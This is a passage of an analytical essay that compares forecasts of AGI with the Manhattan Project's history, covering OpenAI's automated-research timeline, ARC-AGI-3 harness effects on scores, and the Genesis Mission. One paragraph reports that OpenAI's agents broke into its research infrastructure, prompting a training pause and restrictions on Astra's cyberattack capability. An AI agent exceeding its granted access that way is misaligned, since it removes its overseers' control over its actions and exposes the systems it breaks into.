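But the same essay says there was "still so much we don't know" and that Altman expected more twists and turns. It also does not define AGI. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* gives two definitions that OpenAI has used. One is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The other, agreed with Microsoft, is AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company might know how to meet one definition but not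 the other. Ten months after the essay, Sutskever said the field was returning to an age of research.

Altman wrote in the essay that he believed the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's own figures suggest he was somewhat early. At the start of 2026, its median researcher by agent use still used coding agents only modestly, but by mid-August the median had risen to daily use.

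In October 2025, Altman set out OpenAI's plan to automate its own work, with an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a stronger automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It describes the automated researcher as able to advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) under human supervision.

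This looks like an engineering schedule in several ways. It has a final product, a simpler version to deliver on the way, and a date for each. OpenAI measures its progress and can name some of the bottlenecks, such as computing power and the tasks agents still do badly. It also said it met the first goal on time. Someone with only these facts might reasonably expect the second product about 18 months after the first.

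An engineer would normally be able to explain where the second date came from. In 1942 Fermi's team used measurements to calculate the layer of graphite at which their reactor would start. OpenAI gives no similar calculation for March 2028, and no list of component tasks with an estimate for each. Outsiders cannot tell whether the date comes from a careful internal forecast or is only an ambition.

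The automated researcher may also need abilities that the intern lacks. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents produced. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If agents improve at planning as they have at coding, more of the same work may be enough to produce the automated researcher. But if good research judgement depends on the generalisation that Sutskever thinks is missing, OpenAI could improve its intern for years without producing one.

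OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. Safety problems have already interrupted its work. In July 2026 the company discovered that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure, and it later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted Astra, its most advanced model, because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. The next week it used 59% less computing power for this kind of training on Astra-class models, but moved enough to other models to make up about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model, unlike a general pause, may therefore delay OpenAI's research less than it seems to.

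Under this schedule, OpenAI can use the intern to help build the researcher, so the work might speed up as it goes along. The Manhattan Project had no counterpart to this, because its uranium plants did not design better ones.

### Interests and definitions

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI both gain when people believe them. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essay. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, held $45 billion in assets at its peak, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). OpenAI needs investors to pay for its computing power, and investors are more likely to pay if they think AGI is mainly an engineering problem.

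Aschenbrenner can reply that he also loses money when he is wrong. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that his fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and then lost 65% in the third quarter. In July it had to sell most of its shares. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that he had put about four dollars into shares for every dollar of capital. In a letter to investors dated 24 November, he blamed this borrowing rather than his view of AI. His explanation is plausible, because a fall in share prices over a few weeks is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do research. For the same reason, the earlier gains were weak evidence that he was right about AGI.

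The losses have not made him more cautious about dates. In the same letter, quoted in am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, he predicted "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless governments ban AI. His essay had predicted superintelligence in about 2030.

Dubach reports Aschenbrenner's account that, before his fund existed, he gave up nearly $1 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company. This suggests that he believes what he says and weakens the suspicion that he invented his forecast to raise money, though it does not make the forecast more accurate.

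Some statements by OpenAI's leaders seem to go against their interests. On the weekend when the company announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of faster AI progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Altman said that selling shares in OpenAI to the public in 2026 would be "ill-advised". *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that comments by Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fed investors' fears of a slowdown in AI development. People who only wanted to raise the price of AI companies would probably have kept quiet. But warning that a product is dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful, so these statements do not rule out a financial motive.

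Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or how much help a person may give. A system could therefore meet it whether it completed a few multi-day tasks with frequent corrections or nearly all of them with hardly any.

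By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It includes the time agents spend on tasks they fail to complete.

In OpenAI's defence, it announced the date almost a year ahead, so it did not choose a goal after seeing the results. It also published the intervention rate, which makes the intern look less capable, and called its measurements preliminary. It wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* reports that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already said in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. Brown is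 not independent of OpenAI, but he was comparing the model with people he might otherwise have supervised, which is a more practical test than the official definition.

These replies make it believable that OpenAI has a useful research assistant. They are weaker evidence that it will meet its March 2028 goal, which is even vaguer. Some could argue that today's agents already help to advance deep learning under human supervision, while others could insist that a real researcher must choose its own problems. The programmer Simon Willison suspects that the company is also changing its target, and wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". Aschenbrenner, who complained that people were defining AGI downwards, set a test that is harder to weaken, which is whether a system could fully do the job of an AI researcher. A company with such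 a system would no longer need people to choose its experiments or rescue its agents when they got stuck.

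## The view that the bomb was itself an open-ended project

Some management scholars reject the assumption that Groves's staff knew what work remained once he took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. People who think AI lacks its basic principles and people who think it only needs scaling usually share that assumption. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) argues that much of the necessary knowledge did not exist when the project began and that its leaders could not draw up a reliable plan. He attributes their success to working on several solutions at once.

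If he is right, the scope of the bomb project was not known in advance, and its speed would be poor evidence of how quickly people can finish a well-defined list of tasks. But AI's lack of such a list would not be enough reason to dismiss the comparison, since the bomb's builders would also have lacked one and still finished in three years.

Lenfle says the Manhattan Project's planners faced unforeseeable uncertainty, which earlier research defines as "the inability to recognize and articulate relevant variables and their functional relationships". Planners in this position cannot even list the questions they need to answer. By contrast, a builder who does not know how deep a foundation must go knows the question and can allow for a range of answers. De Meyer, Loch and Pich argue in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* that ordinary risk management does harm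 in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty, because it gives managers false confidence that they have dealt with every risk.

*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* uses a simulation to compare two common ways of coping with unforeseeable uncertainty. In trial-and-error learning, a team changes its actions and even its targets as new information arrives. In selectionism, several teams try different approaches independently, and managers pick the best result afterwards. Lenfle uses an older name for selectionism, "parallel approaches".

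Pursuing several approaches in parallel can raise the chance that one will work. If each has an independent 50% chance of working by the deadline, the chance that at least one works is 75% with two approaches, 88% with three and 94% with four. Each extra approach adds less than the last, and economists at RAND concluded in the 1950s that the benefit fell rapidly beyond three or four. The calculation fails if a single fact can defeat every approach. If uranium-235 had released too few neutrons for a chain reaction, no number of separation plants would have helped.

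The Americans chose this strategy deliberately. In the spring of 1942 James Conant, a chemist who helped to direct American war research, wrote that dropping any of five methods then under development might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle treats all five as ways of separating uranium, but Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) gives the usual account, with three paths for uranium and two for plutonium.

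Groves applied the same principle after he took over. If one method was good and another promising, he wanted to build both, because time mattered more than money. He also ran research, design and construction at the same time, and later wrote that the project did not have "the luxury of awaiting the proof of one step before proceeding with the next".

### How it came to look like a planned project

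Lenfle and Loch (2010), in *Lost Roots*, try to explain why people remember the project so differently. Many project managers now define the mission and the product at the start, then work through a series of stages with a decision at the end of each. Writers on management often trace this phased approach back to the Manhattan Project. Lenfle and Loch find this ironic, because the project began with a mission beyond what was then possible and its solutions had to emerge along the way.

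Economists in the 1950s knew this history. In 1959 RAND's Richard Nelson used the bomb as an example of why it can pay to develop several designs before choosing one. Lenfle and Loch date the change to the 1960s, when Robert McNamara's Department of Defense began to emphasise control. The department and NASA wrote this emphasis into their procedures, and the Project Management Institute, a professional body, taught it to a generation of managers. Experienced managers at Lenfle and Loch's seminars reacted with distaste when they heard how the Manhattan Project had really worked, according to an earlier version of the article quoted in Lloyd's *Lost Roots of Project Management* (2013).

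This explains the project's reputation among managers better than its reputation among people who forecast AI. Feynman called the work mostly engineering because he had worked on it, not because he had read a management textbook. Lenfle and Loch also want their profession to take on more uncertain projects, so a famous example that supports this helps their case. Lenfle relies heavily on Groves's memoirs, and a general describing his own success has some reason to stress how little anyone knew at the start. Quotations from Groves are therefore weaker evidence than the record of what went wrong.

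### Fast neutrons

The first large surprise came before Groves took charge. Uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones, so American physicists thought about chain reactions that used slow neutrons. These work in a reactor, but in a bomb the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. The British had to explain this because, in Ord's account, the US programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years.

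"Did not consider" is a little too strong, because the Americans had the idea of a fast-neutron bomb but did not organise their research around it. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the American government's official report of 1945, records an early suggestion by Fermi that fast neutrons might produce an explosive reaction. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also discussed fast-neutron bombs in detail at an open scientific meeting. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the same official report, that in June 1940 nearly all the work was at Columbia University, where Fermi and Szilard were trying to produce a slow-neutron reaction in uranium and graphite.

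The correction was slow to reach the people who could act on it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Americans had been in touch with Britain's MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, Vannevar Bush, who headed American war research, received a disappointing report on uranium from the National Academy of Sciences in July 1941. Within days he received a draft of the British report, which concluded that fast neutrons could split a critical mass of sufficiently pure uranium-235. By November the Academy had made an explosive reaction in uranium-235 the "special objective" of another report (National Academy of Sciences, 1941).

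This mistake delayed the Americans by up to two years but cost very little money, since the programme was still small. It is an awkward example of unforeseeable uncertainty, because Frisch and Peierls had found the answer in Britain by March 1940. Ord adds that the Soviet programme also worked it out, while the Germans seem not to have. An obstacle that one team cannot foresee may be fairly obvious to another, so a forecaster who talks only to the leading programme can miss it.

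### The plutonium gun

At first, the main design at Los Alamos was a gun that would fire one piece of fissile material into another. Implosion was the backup, and a small group studied a much more powerful fusion weapon that nobody expected to finish during the war. The laboratory's leaders thought the gun would work with both uranium and plutonium. They concentrated on the plutonium version because it was harder, and a successful design would need only minor changes for uranium. The Department of Energy attributes implosion's low priority to how simple and practical the gun seemed.

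Plutonium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. This releases stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the two pieces have come together. Scientists at Los Alamos knew about the danger but had only tiny samples, made with a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) rather than a reactor. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, stress that the project's experimenters lacked adequate theory and instruments.

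The first reactor-made plutonium arrived in April 1944. It split spontaneously at five times the rate of the earlier samples. After further measurements, Groves and Oppenheimer accepted in July that a plutonium gun would never work. This put the whole plutonium effort at risk, including the huge factories then going up at Hanford in Washington State, because the project would soon have plutonium but no weapon that could use it. A gun would work with uranium, but the uranium plants were far behind schedule and the project had almost no uranium-235.

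Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks. According to Atomic Archive, Robert Bacher took over a new division to design the implosion bomb, and George Kistiakowsky led another that worked on its explosives. But on 18 July Oppenheimer told Groves that, in case the measurements were wrong, the laboratory should be able to restart the abandoned work at any point in the next month without losing more than a month. His staff settled the implosion design at the end of February 1945. They were still so unsure of it that Groves reluctantly agreed to use some of the scarce plutonium in a full test, which succeeded on 16 July.

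A year passed between the end of the plutonium gun and the Trinity test, but the setback probably delayed the first bomb by much less than that. The finishing date depended on two routes, each of which required both a material and a weapon:

T = min[max(U, G), max(P, I)]

Here U and P are the dates when enough uranium-235 and plutonium were available, and G and I are the dates when the gun and implosion weapons were ready. A delay to implosion matters only if the weapon is ready later than the plutonium, and even then the uranium route limits its effect. Hanford first sent plutonium to Los Alamos in February 1945, the same month the laboratory settled the implosion design. Much of the work on implosion therefore took place while the laboratory would have been waiting for plutonium anyway.

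Ord suggests that if scientists had known from the start that plutonium required implosion, they might have thought it too difficult and given up on plutonium. Better information in 1942 could have led planners to make a worse decision and forecasters to predict a later date than the project achieved.

The foreword to the official Los Alamos history gives a calmer account, describing a largely "rational" pattern of development and denying that August 1944 marked a major break in the laboratory's work, despite the reorganisation. Its compilers were insiders, and they credit Oppenheimer and the unity of everyone involved for the result. But the two accounts are compatible, because the laboratory kept the same goal and already had people working on implosion, so it could change its main design without starting again. Lenfle is right that nobody had planned this change, though the decision to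 fund a backup had prepared the laboratory for it.

### Factories without proven processes

The two largest industrial gambles also went wrong. One was gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes by passing a gas through a porous barrier. Groves's engineers began building the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1943, before anyone had a good enough barrier, because they assumed researchers would produce one by the time the plant was ready. The type they had chosen proved too hard to manufacture to the required standard, so Groves switched to another in January 1944. Workers then had to strip and re-equip a factory built to make the first type.

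Lenfle recounts that by the spring of 1944 every separation method was behind schedule. The diffusion plant did not begin producing until January 1945, and in April it proved able to deliver the quantities the project needed. The plant had other problems besides the barrier, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay the barrier caused. But the plant accounted for about a quarter of the whole project's spending, and for most of 1944 it could not enrich uranium for a bomb. In the meantime, the electromagnetic plant kept the uranium route going with a different and more expensive method of separating isotopes.

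Everyone involved understood that the plant needed a barrier, but they didn't know how to make one. In 1942, a careful forecaster could have listed the barrier as a problem to solve but would have had little basis for guessing how long that would take.

The trouble at Hanford was much less expected. DuPont, the chemical company in charge of the plant, started the first large reactor in September 1944. It ran for several hours, then lost power and shut down. After a pause it recovered, then stopped again. The physicist John Wheeler and his colleagues soon traced the problem to a neutron-absorbing by-product of fission that built up while the reactor ran and decayed after it stopped.

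DuPont's engineers had left room for more fuel than the physicists' calculations required, which some physicists had thought wasteful. The extra fuel supplied enough neutrons to overcome the problem, and the reactor reached full power around the end of the year, after a delay of about three months. Without the spare capacity, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactor while other large reactors of the same type were already under construction.

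Smaller reactors had run for nearly two years without revealing how serious this effect would be. It became obvious only at Hanford's scale, so the scientists could hardly have learned it from routine work on the earlier reactors. Later events suggest that this knowledge was valuable. According to Ord, the American government published its official report on the bomb in August 1945, then deleted a sentence about this effect from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

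### Separation methods in series

In June 1944 the project found a use for a method that Groves's planners had discarded at the beginning because it could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb. The method was thermal diffusion, which uses differences in temperature, and Philip Abelson was using it to separate uranium for the Navy. Oppenheimer suggested using it only for the first, slight enrichment, then passing the product to the other plants.

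Groves gave an engineering company 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant, and production began early in 1945. A committee at Oak Ridge then worked out how best to combine the three methods. Ord writes that each method worked most efficiently at a different level of enrichment, so running them in series greatly improved efficiency.

Earlier scholars had described parallel approaches as a race, in which managers wait until they know enough and then choose a winner. Lenfle considers his main discovery to be that Groves and Oppenheimer also combined approaches and added a new one partway through. He thinks this "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb".

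He makes the break in mid-1944 look sharper than it was. Groves had already planned in 1943 to pass partly enriched uranium from the gaseous diffusion plant to the electromagnetic one, and Oppenheimer's suggestion extended that plan to a third method. The claim that the suggestion saved the uranium bomb is also hard to prove, because the other plants were improving at the same time. But for about two years, the project's leaders clearly failed to see the use of a method they knew about. The Navy, which ran its work separately, had kept that method available.

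### The abandoned centrifuge

The project's leaders made one wrong decision that they never corrected. Late in 1942, they dropped the centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, after the American machines ran into mechanical trouble. Ord calls it the most obvious method of all. British and Soviet teams also gave up on theirs. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work, and centrifuges became the most efficient way to separate uranium, by Ord's estimate about 50 times as efficient as the other approaches.

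This is close to what Conant had feared when he warned about backing the slower horse. The successful centrifuge required only fairly minor innovations, all using existing engineering techniques. Ord thinks the wartime teams committed too early to one basic design and then adjusted its details when they should have reconsidered the design itself. The Americans tried several methods of separation, but too few designs for the centrifuge. Ord concludes that they could have made centrifuges work during the war, though he can't know whether they would have done so in time to affect the result.

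Uranium separation took more than half of the project's money, so dropping the centrifuge may have been its most expensive mistake. It is also the easiest mistake to overlook in a history of the successful bomb, because it caused no crisis, whereas the failure of the plutonium gun forced everyone to respond. People know the centrifuge was a missed opportunity only because others returned to it later, and there may have been more missed opportunities that nobody revisited.

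### Whether the scope was known

Someone who still sees the bomb as a project of known scope can point out that none of these surprises overturned its basic physics. Uranium-235 and plutonium both sustained chain reactions, as physicists expected. Gaseous diffusion separated isotopes once the plant had a good barrier, and the Hanford reactor needed only more fuel.

The physics was not completely certain at the beginning, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official Los Alamos history, reports that in April 1943 nobody had measured how many neutrons fast fission released, and the reaction might have been slower than physicists assumed. It was still possible, "although extremely unlikely", that such facts would rule out an efficient explosion. Early experiments at Los Alamos gave favorable results, and according to Atomic Archive,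 theory and experiment then both indicated that either uranium-235 or plutonium would explode if the laboratory could design a suitable bomb. The project had been running for months before its staff confirmed some of the facts it depended on, but those facts matched their predictions.

In Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says he thinks the bomb was very hard to build but fairly easy to predict, because several physicists could estimate with pen and paper what it would do. He also rejects the idea that the rest was just "engineering details", because the project met many unexpected obstacles and needed great ingenuity to overcome them. Physicists could correctly predict what the bomb would do while knowing much less about how to build it.

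Each of these problems also had a definite test of success. Operators could see whether the Hanford reactor kept running, chemists could measure how much uranium-235 a sample contained, and observers at Trinity could see whether the device exploded. When a method failed, the project's leaders usually found out quickly and could move people and money elsewhere.

This weakens Lenfle's broader conclusion that managers of exploratory projects cannot define either the goal or the means of reaching it in advance. For the Manhattan Project, that was true only of the means. Lenfle himself quotes the purpose of Los Alamos, which was to produce a practical weapon that used a fast-neutron chain reaction, and this purpose did not change.

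"Unforeseeable" is also too strong for several of his examples. By the strict definition, planners must fail to recognise the relevant variable at all. But scientists at Los Alamos knew that stray neutrons might make the plutonium gun fail, and everyone knew about the missing barrier. The Hanford shutdown probably comes closest to meeting the definition, though DuPont had prepared for trouble in general. Still, a forecaster gains little from knowing that a problem exists if nobody can say whether it will take two months or two years to solve.

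The reply therefore considerably narrows the meaning of "known scope." The project had a settled goal from the start and enough of the science by 1942 or 1943, but it never had a complete list of problems. When Groves was appointed, a planner could have listed separation, plutonium production and weapon design, but would have given implosion too little time and left out the Hanford effect.

Barak reports Richard Rhodes's estimate that stolen details such as implosion and the Hanford effect saved the Soviet Union about two years, which gives a rough measure of how much was missing. The Soviet programme was much smaller, so Groves's staff might not have saved the same amount of time had they known these details from the start. But two years is long compared with the three that the Manhattan Project took, which suggests that finding the tasks was a large part of the work.

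The project finished quickly anyway because its leaders could afford alternatives and spare capacity. Ord also credits their strict timetable, since the two very different routes produced bombs that were used within three days of each other. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, think managers of large projects could still learn from Groves's flexibility. They accept that some of his successes might be hard to repeat, because fewer outside groups had a say in a wartime national project.

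Parallel approaches also depended on the fixed goal. Lenfle points out that Groves could combine the uranium plants because they all made the same product at different levels of enrichment. The common product also let him compare the plants by how much uranium-235 each delivered and when. If the teams had worked towards different products, he could still have funded all of them, but he would have had no common measure of which was ahead or when the job was done.

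## The view that AI has no single product or finish line

After the Trinity test in July 1945, the Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina contrast this with AGI, where people disagree about how they would know they had built it. If they are right, the bomb would be a poor guide even if AI researchers already had all the science they needed, because AI is not a single device with a completion date. Anyone estimating how long AI will take therefore has to specify which milestone they mean.

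Martin and Halina point to research on animal minds, where specialists still struggle to agree on what counts as general intelligence or how to test for it. One difficulty is that an animal can pass a test for a simpler reason than the experimenter assumes. Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for small changes in his questioner's posture. An AI model can similarly pass a test because its training data included close copies of the questions, whereas a nuclear explosion is much harder to misinterpret.

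AI researchers also have no common product. The war allowed the American government to put almost all of the most relevant experts to work on one military goal. Most AI researchers work for competing companies, which respond to profit and each decide what to build and sell.

### The electrical grid

Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid than with nuclear weapons. The grid grew piecemeal, starting in the private sector, while people disagreed about what form it should take and who should control it. It needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Its effects eventually reached almost everywhere, but no single event marked its completion.

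This comparison changes which questions a forecaster can sensibly ask. Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York began supplying customers in 1882. About half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s, and most farms still had none ten years later. Someone in 1880 predicting when electricity would "arrive" could have given any of these dates and been right, depending on what "arrive" meant.

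The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for this kind of comparison in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles important earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Invention can be fast while adoption takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work and need evidence that a product is safe. For example, factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, when they rearranged their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

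In a second essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone because anyone could see whether it worked and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

Their argument is stronger for predictions about the whole economy than for predictions about what AI can do inside the companies that build it, because those companies can adopt their own products much faster than a hospital can. If AI takes over AI research first, as Aschenbrenner expected, slow adoption elsewhere might not delay that step much.

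The reply to Aschenbrenner, which also compares AI to electricity, is that governments can keep military secrets without controlling a whole industry. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private industry. A bomber needs jet engines, but a country with jet engines cannot copy the bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers.

Aschenbrenner's own evidence partly supports this argument. He noted that GPT-4 alone could solve only about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, but an agent program called Devin raised this to 14% to 23%. If a model needs this much added software and knowledge of its user's business, it resembles electricity, an input to many products. The argument fails if one model can do almost any task on command without such additions, and governments would then have good reason to control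 the model itself.

The economic historian Adam Tooze rejected the comparison with the bomb for a different reason in a Financial Times column on 2 October 2026. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) quotes his column, which describes the difference as "political economy". He argues that private greed, risky debt and financial engineering drive AI, whereas the state paid for the bomb. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

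The Manhattan Project had a finish line because its one customer, the American government, wanted one thing, a bomb. AI companies have to keep selling to many customers to repay their investors, so no particular achievement would give them a reason to stop. The contrast is less sharp after 1945, because the Trinity test ended the race to a first bomb but the government kept building nuclear weapons for decades.

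Tooze also thinks people find historical comparisons comforting because they already know how the story ended. A forecaster who compares AI to the Manhattan Project is choosing a story in which the builders succeeded within three years.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI

The scientists at the Trinity test could tell immediately that their bomb had worked, but OpenAI's leaders have been less definite about when AI reached AGI. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this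 model. Windows Central reports an even looser claim from Altman, that AGI might already have "whooshed by".

OpenAI's evidence for Astra's abilities included its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation built from unfamiliar turn-based games. Players receive no instructions, so they have to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan their moves. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test therefore measures both whether a player finishes and how many moves they need.

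ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two top scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

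| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the standard harness at the highest. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

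Many reports compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, before it released Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI staff changed both settings to match the company's own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%, which suggests that a player can score well below 100% and still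 do as well as a typical person.

OpenAI has a reasonable case. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and OpenAI's customers can use the same memory features as the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% score is therefore better evidence of what people can do with Astra. But ARC Prize needs a common harness to compare models from different companies, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. It now plans to publish both kinds of score.

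ARC Prize did not consider Astra to be AGI, even after the higher score. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median for people who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and it called the result "a material milestone". But its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize had also warned, when it launched the test, that a top score would not prove AGI.

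ARC Prize's definition makes it very hard to prove that AI has reached AGI. One failure can show that a model lacks a skill people have, but no finite set of games can show that it could acquire every such skill. A forecaster who uses this definition can still be fairly sure when AI has not reached AGI.

Other results make it even harder to treat Astra's score as a finish line. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If a nearly perfect score were enough for AGI, Claude Opus 5 could be called AGI too. On a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra initially scored no higher than the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt that index with harder tasks.

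Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for never defining AGI, and Marcus for passing over a definition he had helped to develop in favour of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Both men also have a stake in the answer, since Huang's company sells AI chips and Marcus has his bet to consider.

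OpenAI and Microsoft once had a practical reason to agree on a finish line, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until AGI. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would check any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Willison quotes a joint statement from February 2026 that left the definition of AGI and the process unchanged. By May the companies had removed the AGI clause, and iClarified (2026) reports that their terms now follow fixed dates.

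The two companies also changed other important terms, including Microsoft's exclusive rights, so the difficulty of recognising AGI may not have been their reason for choosing a fixed date. But a fixed date is easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. The companies had a great deal of money at stake and could define AGI however they liked, yet they ended up with an agreement that does not need a definition.

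### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is an American government AI project. Both Trump and Gil, the Energy Department official who directs it, call it the administration's "Manhattan or Apollo project", according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026). Its main goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes this as the goal from the start, but FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* lists it among the goals that officials added during the first year, along with several for quantum computing.

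Gil has also described the mission in terms that hardly fit the Manhattan Project. Groves's project worked in secret and took three years. In January 2026, Gil told an audience, "It's not like we're going under a rock," and promised results "on an ongoing basis" rather than a finished product after three years, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he said the monthly milestones "tend to be more than one thing" and complained that people paid too much attention to the AI and too little to the science it was for.

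In the mission's first year, the Energy Department unveiled a computing platform for scientists, and teams at the national laboratories prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI. MeriTalk, in a promotional account of an event it hosted, quotes Gil as saying that the mission had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects across all 50 states. About 15 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion. Industry partners committed another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing power and access to models rather than cash.

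Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A draft from the Senate's appropriations committee would limit funding for Genesis work in three of the department's offices to about $467.8 million. Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission's impact, and Zhang reports that Gil rejected claims that his office was diverting money from other research. For comparison, Martin and Halina put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in 2019 money.

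These figures measure effort and don't show how close the mission is to its goal. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development, by Gil's count, so doubling its productivity would mean getting results for that sum that would now cost $2 trillion. Doubling over ten years at a steady rate would require growth of about 7.2% a year, so checking the first year's progress would mean detecting a 7% improvement in the output of American science.

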